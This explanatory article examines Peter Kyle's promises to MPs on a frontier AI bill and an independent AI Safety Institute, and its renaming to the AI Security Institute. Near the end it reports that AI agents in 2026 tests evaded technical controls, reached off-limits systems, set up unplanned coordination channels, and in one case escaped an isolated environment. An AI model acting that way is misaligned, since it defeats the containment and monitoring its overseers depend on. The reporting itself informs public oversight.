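# Peter Kyle's answers to MPs on the frontier AI bill and the renaming of the AI Safety Institute

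## What Kyle told MPs, and when

Peter Kyle, the UK's technology secretary from July 2024 to September 2025, promised a committee of MPs that the government would write frontier AI companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a handful of companies build. Kyle also promised that the government would make its own AI testing body, then called the AI Safety Institute, independent of ministers. He later renamed it the AI Security Institute.

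According to Parliament's records, Kyle made both promises in oral evidence on 3 December 2024 and explained the new name in a letter to the committee's chair dated 24 February 2025. The records contain no sign of a 2025 hearing at which the committee questioned him, though a common description places all of this in a single hearing that year.

Kyle, the Labour MP for Hove and Portslade, ran the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee ("the Committee") scrutinised DSIT. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP and engineer, told the December hearing that she and Kyle had worked together in opposition on some of the department's policies. The institute, abbreviated to AISI under both its names, tests and researches advanced AI for the government. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set it up, and the technology news site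 eWeek dates its launch to the first AI Safety Summit, in November 2023.

Andy Burnham has since broken up DSIT, one of his first moves as prime minister, as Tevye Markson (2026) reported in *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*. Responsibility for AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the government's July 2026 fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. The Committee is now called the Science and Technology Committee, and Onwurah still chaired it in August 2026.

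### How a committee hearing works

A select committee is a group of MPs from several parties, none of them ministers, whom the House of Commons appoints to monitor a department or a subject. The House appointed this one to examine DSIT's spending, administration and policy, according to the front matter of its report *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms*. The Committee asks questions and publishes the answers, but it cannot make law or give ministers orders. Much of its questioning happens in inquiries on a chosen topic, which usually end in a report. It also holds general sessions on a department's work, and Kyle's hearing was one of these.

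A witness giving oral evidence answers members' questions in person, normally in a public, broadcast session. The members choose the subjects and can press again if they find an answer inadequate. A transcript follows, and the witness may ask for corrections, which leave the original words in place. Kyle's corrections appear as seven notes at the end. For example, he had told MPs that over half of the money committed at a recent investment summit was related to AI and life sciences, and he later asked to change this to "a significant amount". Another note corrects his term for the companies' voluntary commitments.

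The minister chooses the subject and timing of a letter to the chair, and what to leave out. The chair can write back, but nobody can interrupt. A letter is therefore a much weaker test of policy than an answer given aloud, though it may well be more exact as a formal statement of that policy.

Kyle's promise at the hearing counts as a commitment, although it has no legal force. The Ministerial Code, the prime minister's rules of conduct for ministers, requires them to give Parliament accurate and truthful information and to correct mistakes at the earliest opportunity, so a minister who describes government policy to a committee is expected to mean it. Kyle's words also stay on the public record, and the same MPs can call him back, or call a successor, and read them out.

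Onwurah made that purpose explicit in her third question on 3 December, when she asked what the Committee should hold Kyle to account for if he came back in six months, as she hoped he would. He named research that serves national priorities, the digital transformation of government departments, and technology that gives citizens more power over public services. He did not mention the frontier AI bill or AISI's independence. He made firm promises on both late in the session, in response to another member's question about AI legislation.

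### The pledges Kyle brought with him

A law on frontier AI was already Labour policy when Kyle took office. In its manifesto for the July 2024 general election, Labour promised to make sure that companies build AI safely and people use it safely, by "introducing binding regulation" on the few firms behind the most powerful models. It also promised to outlaw the making of sexually explicit deepfakes. A year later, the Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Olney quoted the pledge in full in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill to be further delayed* (2025), urging the government to act on it without further delay.

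The King's Speech followed on 17 July 2024. Ministers write this speech, and the monarch reads it at the opening of a parliamentary session to announce the government's planned laws. The King said the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models".

Both texts are aimed at the few developers at the frontier, not everyone who uses AI, but one promises more than the other. "Introducing binding regulation" describes something a government will do, while "seek to establish" leaves room for failing, or for not having decided yet what the law should contain. At the hearing in December, Allison Gardner, the Labour member who raised the subject, spoke as if the promise were firm. She told Kyle that he had "reiterated in the King's Speech that that is happening", and he did not correct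 her.

Neither of these sentences mentions AISI, so the promise to make the institute independent of ministers comes from what Kyle and his colleagues said after the election. His answer to the Committee therefore matters more than it would if he had been repeating the manifesto.

### The record, date by date

Kyle first appeared before a select committee as secretary of state on 5 November 2024, in the House of Lords. He confirmed this to the chair, Baroness Brown of Cambridge, at the start of the Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024). Her committee consists of peers and is separate from the Commons committee that now has the same name. Kyle presented the early date as a sign of good will on transparency and promised the peers regular progress updates.

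The Commons hearing followed four weeks later, on 3 December. Ten members attended, including George Freeman, a former Conservative minister who welcomed the continuity with his own government's policies. Onwurah had set aside two hours, and the questions in roughly the first half hour were mostly about the department's reorganisation, research budgets and economic growth. Artificial intelligence came up near the end. Gardner's question about the AI bill is number 44 of the 47 in the transcript, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024, HC 504).

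Kyle made both promises in his answer. The law would put the companies' voluntary commitments "on a statutory footing", meaning they would have a basis in an Act of Parliament. AISI would become an arm's-length body, one that the government funds but ministers do not run day to day. Gardner then asked who would monitor AI systems after their release. The remaining questions were about a research funding agency and social media algorithms, so nobody followed up by asking Kyle when the bill would appear.

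The mistaken year plausibly comes from the transcript itself. Its front page records that the House ordered it to be published on 3 December 2024, but UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2025), the official catalogue entry, gives the publication date as 21 January 2025, seven weeks after the hearing. Anyone who mistook the publication date for the hearing date would have placed Kyle before the Committee in 2025. The Committee also sat on 21 January, which adds to the confusion, but that session was for its inquiry into misinformation. Its *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* transcript (2025) for that day opens with witnesses from the Muslim Council of Britain, a migrants' rights charity and Sunderland City Council.

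For the rest of his time at DSIT, Kyle's recorded dealings with the Committee were in writing. On 29 January 2025 he sent Onwurah the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science by about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. On 14 February he announced AISI's new name at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. He explained the change in a letter to Onwurah on 24 February, chiefly on the grounds that the institute concentrates on serious risks with security implications. The same day he made a written statement to the Commons, which, like a letter, involved no questions. A colleague repeated the statement in the Lords (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

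The letter became public on 12 March, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Correspondence from Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025). Kyle sent one more letter that touched on AI in June, replying to three committee chairs, including Onwurah, about a working group on AI and copyright. The government apologised for not consulting the chairs beforehand, according to the summary in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), a page on an independent site that republishes committee papers.

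Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025, and he became business secretary. The frontier AI bill had not appeared by then. Kendall gave her first evidence to the Committee on 3 December 2025.

### Whether Kyle came back in 2025

The best evidence that Kyle did not return in the spring or summer is a remark Onwurah made when she welcomed Kendall that morning. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Secretary of State for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025) records her saying that it was "almost a year to the day since we heard from your predecessor, Peter Kyle". It was exactly a year. Onwurah had chaired the 2024 hearing, and she would hardly have mentioned it if Kyle had appeared again since.

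She may have meant only general sessions, so Kyle could still have appeared in a narrower inquiry. The Committee ran three pieces of work in 2025 in which a technology secretary might have appeared.

One was on digital government, a subject Kyle cared about a great deal. The Committee's *Digital centre of government* inquiry page lists four sessions between May and November. The minister who gave evidence was Ian Murray, in November, after Kyle had left the department. The Committee's *Digital centre of government* transcript (2025) records a further session on 25 March, with four outside experts and no minister.

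The government sent Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, a junior minister at DSIT, to the misinformation inquiry on 29 April. The other sessions listed on the Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* inquiry page (2024) were with technology companies, advertisers, researchers and regulators. The Committee held a joint session on AI and copyright with the Culture, Media and Sport Committee on 4 February. The witnesses listed in UK Parliament's *AI and copyright* (2025) came from AI start-ups, publishing and music.

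These inquiry pages are incomplete. They omit the sessions of 21 January and 25 March, so the absence of Kyle's name from a page proves little by itself. UK Parliament's *Science, Innovation and Technology Committee* list of current work, from late 2025, helps somewhat because it has one entry for the work of DSIT, opened on 28 November 2024, a few days before the hearing that everyone agrees took place. That list also omits some titles. Still, all the evidence, including Onwurah's remark, points the same way, and a chair would be unlikely to forget a public hearing with a cabinet minister.

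The witness list in Beyond the Vote's *The work of the Department for Business and Trade* (2025) confirms that Kyle gave oral evidence to the Commons Business and Trade Committee on 11 November 2025. This appearance may be a second source of the confusion. By then he was business secretary and no longer responsible for AISI.

When Kyle told the Committee that AISI would be free of ministers, it was still called the AI Safety Institute, and no member had reason to ask about a change of name. He later changed the name at a conference in Germany and then wrote to the chair. He remained in post for more than six months afterwards, but the Committee had no public hearing in that time where it could question him about the decision.

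MPs could also question Kyle in the Commons chamber, where an exchange usually lasts a minute or two, or table written questions, as Olney did about the frontier AI bill. Neither allows the sustained questioning that a committee can manage in two hours. MPs had reason to ask about the bill and about making the institute independent of ministers, because the letter and the written statement of 24 February mention neither.

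## The bill Kyle described: making voluntary commitments law

Kyle made his two promises when Allison Gardner asked what the key components of the AI bill would be. He spent most of his answer giving reassurance about what he called the companies' "voluntary code". According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee transcript, he said he was "merely putting it on to a statutory footing". He said twice that the level of regulation would stay the same, the second time addressing any companies that might be listening.

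If so, the companies' existing promises are the best guide to what the bill would have contained. Kyle did not describe those promises at the hearing, and he called them by the wrong name.

### What the companies had promised

Kyle later asked for "the voluntary code" to be corrected to "the voluntary commitments agreed at the AI Safety Summits", and the correction appears as a footnote. The commitments were several promises from two summits, with different participants and different wording, some of it very loose, whereas a code would be a single document with rules that a drafter could copy into a bill. Without the footnote, a reader could also think Kyle meant the voluntary code of conduct that the G7 countries had adopted, which Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) mentions among Google's pledges.

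The first summit took place at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On its second day, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union met Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The UK Government, as host, recorded what the participants acknowledged in a chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023). They agreed that it was important to work together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. Governments accepted a role in making sure that outsiders tested models "developed within their countries" before and after deployment.

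In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) called this a "landmark agreement" and welcomed the companies' willingness to deepen Britain's "privileged access" to their models. UKTN (2023) reported the same day that it was unclear whether the testing plan was binding. The statement contains no timetable for handing over a model and no penalty.

Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had made a firmer promise shortly before the summit. They agreed to give AISI access to their latest models before release, according to *Safety first?* (2024) by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and data policy. Citing press reports, the institute added that three of the four major developers had since failed to provide the access AISI requested.

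The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced a more detailed text. Sixteen organisations agreed to it: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. The policy archive AGORA holds the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each organisation promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds, the levels of risk the company would consider intolerable unless it reduced them. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model it could not keep below its thresholds. The companies also promised to be open about how they carried this out, and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments took part in assessing their models.

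None of the sixteen companies promised in this text to give AISI a model. Companies "should" consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", including those by their "home governments", meaning the governments of the countries where they have their headquarters. None of the sixteen has its headquarters in Britain. Google DeepMind does, but its American owner signed the text.

Not all the companies kept the simplest promise, which was to publish a framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies as of March 2025, a month after the French summit. Two of them, Magic and Nvidia, were not among the original sixteen, so six of the sixteen were missing from the list.

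### From promise to legal duty

Kyle argued that frontier AI is unusually powerful, and that it can do great good but also pose "quite specific challenges", which he did not list. He said nobody who understood this could "go on TV and justify" leaving such power to a voluntary code among the companies. He therefore wanted to make the companies' promises law without changing their content.

No member disputed the first premise. The second is about what a politician could defend in public, and it does not depend on any company having broken its commitments. Kyle did not accuse any company of that, although the Ada Lovelace Institute's account of the missing access would have helped his case.

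Enacting the Seoul commitments as they stand would oblige companies to follow rules they write themselves, which is odd if companies should not be left to decide how to handle such power. The commitments leave almost everything important to each company. It chooses its own thresholds, judges whether it has met them, and may change its approach later if it explains why.

Such a law could still be useful. It would prohibit a developer from ignoring its own published framework when a competitor was about to overtake it, and it could cover developers that had never signed anything. But it would constrain a company with a vague framework less than one with a strict framework, so somebody would have to set a minimum standard. No agreed standard existed. The governments at Seoul had only agreed to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe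 AI risks*.

A statute also needs precise definitions. The Seoul text defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This standard rises whenever a better model comes out, and companies can use it to argue that a model is exempt. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025 because it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning was that its o3 and o4-mini models did better on many benchmarks. Kyle confused matters further by telling Gardner that he was talking about "frontier AI, not general-purpose AI", when frontier AI is a type of general-purpose AI.

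The government had not settled the definition by 10 January 2025, when it replied to an earlier Committee report on AI governance. It agreed that AI needed specific legislation but left the question of how to cover the most powerful models to a consultation, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Kyle did not say who would enforce the law or what the penalty would be. In the Lords on 5 November, Lord Strasburger had cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about loss of control and asked Kyle whether AISI would "have teeth to step in" if it found a model unsafe. Kyle replied that the dangers were serious and that he was putting AISI on a statutory footing, but he did not mention any power to intervene. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted AISI and other regulators to be able to compel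 access to models and training data, and to block unsafe releases. It called testing "meaningless" without the power to block. That seems too strong, since a government that knows about a dangerous ability can at least warn people and prepare for it.

### When a developer withholds a model

A developer might decline to give AISI a new model before release. Google did something close to this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it released on 25 March 2025. In August 2025, it told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI only after release. Google published the model card, which describes the model and its safety tests, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. A longer version published on 28 April mentioned outside testers but didn't name them.

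Sixty parliamentarians signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust". Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments. The critics had a reasonable case about the late safety report, although the Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting on an individual model. The text offers little support for their complaint about testing, because Google did not promise in it to involve AISI. The earlier promise of access before release supports that complaint better. If the Ada Lovelace Institute described the promise correctly, Google fell short of it.

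It made little practical difference who was right. An MP had already asked DSIT in July for its assessment of Google's compliance. In the department's written answer, *Google*, Clark (2025) said that ministers "expect all signatories to the Seoul commitments to stand by their agreements" and that AISI was in discussions with the major developers. The minister did not say whether Google had complied and mentioned no sanction.

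If an Act required frontier developers to give AISI access a fixed number of days before release, AISI, or a regulator acting on its advice, would demand the model. The developer might answer that the model was not at the frontier, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. Or it might say that it had not really deployed the model. Google's head of product for Gemini, for example, called the March release "experimental", though Google offered it to all its free users within days. A court could settle either argument if the Act defined the terms. If the developer lost and still refused access, the regulator could fine it or stop it from offering the model in Britain, if Parliament had created those powers.

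An American company might prefer to launch late in Britain, or not at all. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought access to a market of nearly 70 million people would be enough incentive to comply, which is plausible for a popular chatbot but less certain for a product with few British customers. Even if the developer complied and AISI found something alarming, a duty to submit a model for testing would not by itself allow anyone to stop the release.

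The summit texts lack most of this machinery, and they don't commit most developers to testing by AISI at all. A bill that made such testing compulsory would therefore have raised the level of regulation, despite what Kyle told the sector. To leave the level unchanged, the bill would have had to let most developers release a model without showing it to AISI.

Kyle had described a more demanding bill to the Lords Science and Technology Committee four weeks earlier. He said the law would compel companies to hand over their models before release so that "the relevant safety institute" could test them. The word "relevant" leaves it unclear whether an American company would have to go to AISI or could use the institute in its own country. His December account otherwise matches this one closely, with the same two components in the same order, but in it he praised AISI's pre-deployment testing without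 saying that companies would have to take part. He may have left the point out. The press took compulsory testing to be the policy. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) described it as one key focus of the bill.

Labour had gone further in opposition. During the Bletchley summit it promised a binding requirement to submit new models for independent tests before release, UKTN reported. By February 2024 it also wanted companies to tell the government when they planned to build systems above a certain level of capability, and to test them under "independent oversight", according to Computing's *Labour party plans to force AI developers to share test data*. *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety* (Davies, 2024) reported that Kyle told a technology conference that June "we don't seek to disrupt the voluntary code", though he still wanted to make the labs release their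 safety data. He mentioned none of these extra duties to Gardner in December.

### Before and after release

Gardner then turned to what happens once people are using an AI system. She was worried about a "lack of interest and focus on post-deployment monitoring and control". She asked how the government would handle this. She also asked how AISI would work with both the Regulatory Innovation Office, which tries to speed up the regulation of new technologies, and ARIA, an agency that funds high-risk research.

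Kyle said those organisations would not interact. AISI had to concentrate entirely on safety before deployment, and after that each sector's regulator would be responsible. The government had asked every regulator to assess how "non-frontier AI" would affect its sector, and DSIT would provide funding where needed. He said that AI would affect everything from radiography to the National Grid, and that he did not want a law that "tries to name every possible use of it". That range of uses is a good reason to avoid a single law for all AI, because a medicines regulator, for example, knows far more about hospital equipment than AISI does.

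Kyle's division of labour leaves a gap, however, because he divided the work in two different ways, by whether the AI is a frontier model and by whether it has been released. Neither AISI nor the regulators cover a frontier model that is already on sale, because AISI has finished its work and the regulators are assessing non-frontier AI. If the same fault in one model affects a bank's chatbot and a hospital's triage tool, two regulators may each see a faulty product without either being responsible for the model.

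The line also fits badly with the promises Kyle wanted to enact. The Bletchley participants wanted tests before and after deployment, and the Seoul signatories promised to assess risks throughout a model's life. As the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out, small changes to a product can override its safety features, so a test of one version may reveal little about the version people eventually use.

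Gardner objected that harms grow as more people use a system, and can be missed when one regulator hands over to another. She gave the example of medical AI, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates during development. The Care Quality Commission takes over when a hospital or clinic uses it to deliver care. "At that point, who is in charge of what?" she asked, noting that AI keeps changing.

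Before Kyle could respond, Onwurah suggested that he write to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Kyle sent a follow-up letter dated 14 December, which the Committee published on 10 February 2025. He also had a note added to the transcript, saying that in most cases existing regulators were "best placed to apply rules to the use of AI".

The health regulators have done some work on the problem. The MHRA, the Care Quality Commission and two other bodies run a joint service that advises developers and health providers on which rules apply to them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Health Services*. New rules on monitoring medical devices after sale took effect in June 2025. Yet in December 2025, a year after Gardner's question, the MHRA was still asking for evidence on how to regulate AI in healthcare, according to HTN's *MHRA issues call for evidence on regulation of AI in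 healthcare* (2025).

In January 2026 Kyle, by then business secretary, and Kendall, his successor at DSIT, signed a letter to regulators (Kendall and Kyle, 2026, *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*). The letter went to nineteen regulators and asked each to publish by May a plan for enabling safe AI innovation, according to a minister's written answer to Gardner, who had asked about handovers between regulators (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The regulators were also asked to report every year on how their approach had helped innovation and growth in their sector.

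## The institute: independence from ministers, and safety or security

Kyle also promised Gardner that he would make AISI independent of ministers, and about ten weeks later he renamed it. The promise concerned who directs the institute, while the new name concerned which risks it studies. An institute independent of ministers could still study only weapons or every kind of harm, as could one under their direction.

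### Who directs AISI

Kyle wanted the companies and the public to see that Britain had a safety body that would stay out of "the rough and tumble of politics". He said no minister, "including me", would play games with it. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee transcript, he also promised AISI a long-term future, with objectives "set in statute". He mentioned that its relationships with developers were commercially sensitive. A company that gives AISI an unreleased model has good reason to care whether a politician can use the results.

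This promise would protect AISI from ministers in two ways. Moving it out of the department would take daily decisions away from them, and writing its objectives into an Act would stop a minister from changing its purpose without going to Parliament. The second protection is stronger, because a government can create and abolish some kinds of arm's-length body without Parliament's approval. Even a statutory body is not fully independent, since ministers usually control its budget and appoint its chair. Neither protection would give AISI any power over companies, which Parliament would have to grant separately.

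Kyle announced the new name in Munich on 14 February 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said AISI's staff were "not politicians – nor should they be". In the same speech he said he had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. (Anyone can download and run an open model, while a closed one stays under its developer's control.) He also launched a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office. Kyle (2025) used the word "instructed" again in his letter of 24 February, which told Onwurah about the instruction and the new team.

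Kyle was entitled to tell the institute which models to test. AISI was part of his department, and no law yet limited what he could tell it to do. The instruction was also mild, since he chose the models without dictating the results. Open-source systems had been within the institute's scope since the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the policy paper that set out its founding aims. There is also a respectable argument for letting ministers choose the subjects, because deciding which dangers to spend public money on is a political question, and ministers, unlike scientists, can be voted out.

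The decision to exclude bias is harder to reconcile with what Kyle told MPs in December. If an Act had set broad objectives for AISI, a technology secretary would have needed Parliament's agreement to narrow them. Without such an Act, Kyle only had to announce the change. That may not amount to playing games, but statutory objectives exist to prevent ministers from changing an institute's direction in this way.

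In July 2025 an MP asked Kyle whether he planned to give AISI statutory powers. His junior minister Feryal Clark replied, according to UK Parliament's record, that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems, at the point where people use them. She did not mention AISI, and she neither confirmed nor ruled out a plan to give it powers. The MP had not asked about independence, the other half of Kyle's promise. Still, a minister with a plan for either could easily have mentioned it.

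AISI has since moved closer to the centre of government. The government announced its transfer to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, on 21 July 2026, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). The same reorganisation created an AI Taskforce to drive the government's AI strategy and pursue growth, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*. In September, Jade Leung became both vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her double role may well get AISI's findings heard sooner, but it is roughly the opposite of an arm's-length arrangement.

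The institute's legal position is therefore much the same as when Kyle made his promise. It is a unit inside a department, which its website still named as DSIT in October 2026. It cannot make a developer hand over a model. By October 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, all in "voluntary collaboration" with the companies, as Narayan told an MP.

The companies' goodwill did not guarantee AISI access to new models that autumn. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the White House asked the frontier companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. Arm's-length status would not have helped, because the pressure came from a foreign government and the companies were free to comply. A legal duty to provide access might have helped,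 though it would have left the companies facing conflicting demands from two governments.

In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee list "lack of statutory powers for model access" as one of ten gaps. By then, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), ministers had tabled a clause that would let the government inspect AI companies and test their systems. Such a clause would give the government more power without making AISI more independent of it. A separate 2026 proposal for a regulator distinct from AISI would leave the institute as the research body it was set up to be.

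AISI should be accountable to Parliament even if it is independent of ministers, and its record on this is poor. In July 2026, Liam Byrne, who chaired the Business and Trade Committee, asked for the committee's members to meet the institute. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, Byrne (2026) complained that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI then offered a date in the party conference recess, when members would be away. An Act that made AISI independent could also have required it to report to MPs.

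### Where safety and security part

Safety, in the broad sense, means preventing harm from an AI system, whether or not anyone intends it. Security usually means protection against people who intend harm. Ministers also use the word for national security, where the test is how badly a threat could damage the country, whatever its source. The new name could refer to either kind of security.

A model that helps a terrorist make a biological weapon is a security problem in both senses, because there is an attacker and the country is in danger. It is also a safety problem, because the model should have refused and its developer should have built safeguards that held. AISI would have reason to test for this under either name.

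A fraud tool is different because the software does exactly what its user wants. In Munich, Kyle gave the example of attackers who stole $25 million by using live deepfakes to impersonate bank officials on a video call. Such crime is a security matter in the ordinary sense, though only fraud on a very large scale would threaten a nation.

An employer's hiring system might mark down qualified women because it learned from years of decisions that favoured men. Women would lose out on jobs because of a faulty product, but there would be no attack and no danger to the state. This would be a safety problem under the broad definition, but not a security problem under either definition. It is the case that a change of name from safety to security most naturally excludes.

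A model that evades its operators is harder to classify. It might copy itself to another computer, or deceive the people who check its work. This could happen without a human attacker, so the ordinary meaning of security would exclude it, along with the hiring system. But a capable model that nobody can correct could do enough damage to threaten national security, and people would defend against it much as they would against an intruder, by isolating it, limiting what it can reach and watching what it does. Whether AISI still studied loss of control therefore depended on what Kyle meant by "security".

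### What Kyle put in and left out

The letter and the written statement of 24 February list the same threats, all of which involve a person misusing AI: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

Kyle said that other parts of his department were handling bias. The Fairness Innovation Challenge was supporting work on technical and social remedies for discrimination, and a programme on AI assurance was meant to ensure that the wider economy adopted AI responsibly. He presented both as also covering freedom of speech, though neither obviously does. Freedom of speech may not have needed reassigning, because the founding paper's evaluation priorities include disinformation and manipulation but not freedom of speech. Kyle was therefore partly ruling out something AISI had never said it would do.

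Both documents still covered risks from the models themselves. Towards the end of each, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that danger might come from the models as well as from people misusing them, and said "we cannot afford to ignore" it. He had been blunter in Munich, where he said that AISI's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control and that losing control of advanced systems would be "catastrophic". His letter to Onwurah ten days later still included loss of control among the risks but left out both of these remarks.

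### Had AISI always focused on security?

In his written statement to Parliament, Kyle said the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said the institute had focused on security from the start, in the UK government's press release of 14 February, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

The founding paper of November 2023 is the obvious check. It set out four areas for AISI's early evaluations:

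- dual-use capabilities, such as help with cyber-crime, weapons and disinformation campaigns;
- societal impacts, among them biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms and damage to trust in institutions;
- the safety and security of the systems themselves, including how easily people can break their safeguards;
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to attempts to intervene.

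Bias was therefore in the original plan, and the paper also proposed tools for finding it in training data. The AI Safety Institute acted on this plan. In a 2024 progress report, it announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, was joining as research director to lead its work on societal impacts, which suggests that this work was a priority.

The claim is also doubtful because fraud and child sexual abuse do not appear among the 2023 evaluation priorities, and the government itself described the criminal misuse team as new.

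Kyle was right that weapons, cyber-attacks and safeguards had been part of the institute's work from the beginning. He could also fairly say that bias had never been its main business, since "focus" is a loose word. In an ITN interview, reported by Brooksl, he said he was changing the name to be "honest with the public about the work we're actually doing". That reasonably explains the name, but not why he needed to rule bias out. In the press release he promised that AISI's work "won't change", while the department announced in the same document that the institute would not focus on bias. His promise could hold only if AISI was not already working on bias, in which case there was nothing to stop.

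The 2023 paper put "both AI safety and security" in the institute's scope, so the old name, like the new one, described only part of its job.

### The critics and the government's reply

Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, objected most directly, saying he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from AISI's scope, according to LBC's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He said ministers had earlier committed to tackling such harms through AISI, and it was unclear whether they still planned to tackle them anywhere. He cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".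 He worried that if the government stopped examining the data used to train models, the largest internet platforms would decide such questions alone.

Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. AISI had just announced a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and she welcomed the signs that it might investigate the dangers of using frontier AI in defence. But in *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, she warned that officials might give these systems superficial scrutiny and a "clean chit" in the name of security. She wanted evaluators to be insulated from partnerships with industry. The government's press release lent her concern some support, because it also announced an agreement with Anthropic to find uses for AI in public services. A different unit made the agreement, but the same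 department was now seeking to work with a company whose models it tested.

A government spokesperson replied in SC UK's *More Than a Name* that AISI's mandate was "now crystal clear". The spokesperson said the institute would identify and reduce the most serious risks, exactly as the British public expected. Suzanne Button of the software company Elastic told the magazine that the change was a pragmatic response to immediate threats, but that safety and security "must work in tandem".

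There is a fair case for a narrow remit, because AISI is one of very few bodies that can test whether models help with weapons. That work needs secret knowledge that only governments hold, whereas universities and regulators can study a biased hiring tool. But this is a reason to give the work on bias to another body, and Birtwistle asked which body that would be. Kyle's letter named two programmes, one supporting the development of remedies and the other promoting responsible adoption. He did not say that either would test frontier models for bias before release, as AISI's founders had planned to do.

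### Whether research on loss of control shrank

There is little sign that the change from "safety" to "security" has squeezed out work on loss of control. Three of the seven example research areas on the AI Security Institute's own list concern it, compared with one of four areas in 2023. Alignment research covers how reliably AI systems behave as intended. Control research develops ways to oversee a system that may be somewhat misaligned. Work on autonomy measures whether models can do AI research alone, copy themselves or otherwise escape attempts to control them.

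Funding is better evidence than headings. In March 2026 Narayan told an MP that AISI was studying both models' ability to evade human control and their tendency to take misaligned actions. It was also supporting outside research through the Alignment Project, a funding consortium that distributes up to £27 million. The founding paper had offered "exploratory research projects" in this field. On that comparison the work has grown, but these figures don't show whether it grew faster than AISI's work on cyber-attacks, which has also been prominent.

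*Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) reports that AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself went beyond what their operators intended during tests in the summer of 2026. Across these incidents, agents got around technical controls, reached off-limits real systems and set up unplanned channels to coordinate. One broke out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. At AISI the agent had internet access by design. The institute stopped the relevant activity, investigated and published its findings, and it has since been tightening its limits on internet access and adding real-time monitoring. Narayan thought that existing best practice would almost certainly have prevented all of the incidents, which is mildly reassuring about the technology but less reassuring about how the organisations ran their tests. The incidents also support the point about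 overlapping defences, since a model that breaks out of its test environment is both a safety failure and a security breach.

Bias, however, is not on AISI's list of examples. Other parts of the old societal impacts programme continued under new headings. The institute studies how AI influences people's views and how to make society more resilient, and it published a large study of AI persuasion in the journal *Science*. Birtwistle's specific complaint has proved more accurate than the wider fear that AISI would abandon everything except crime and weapons.

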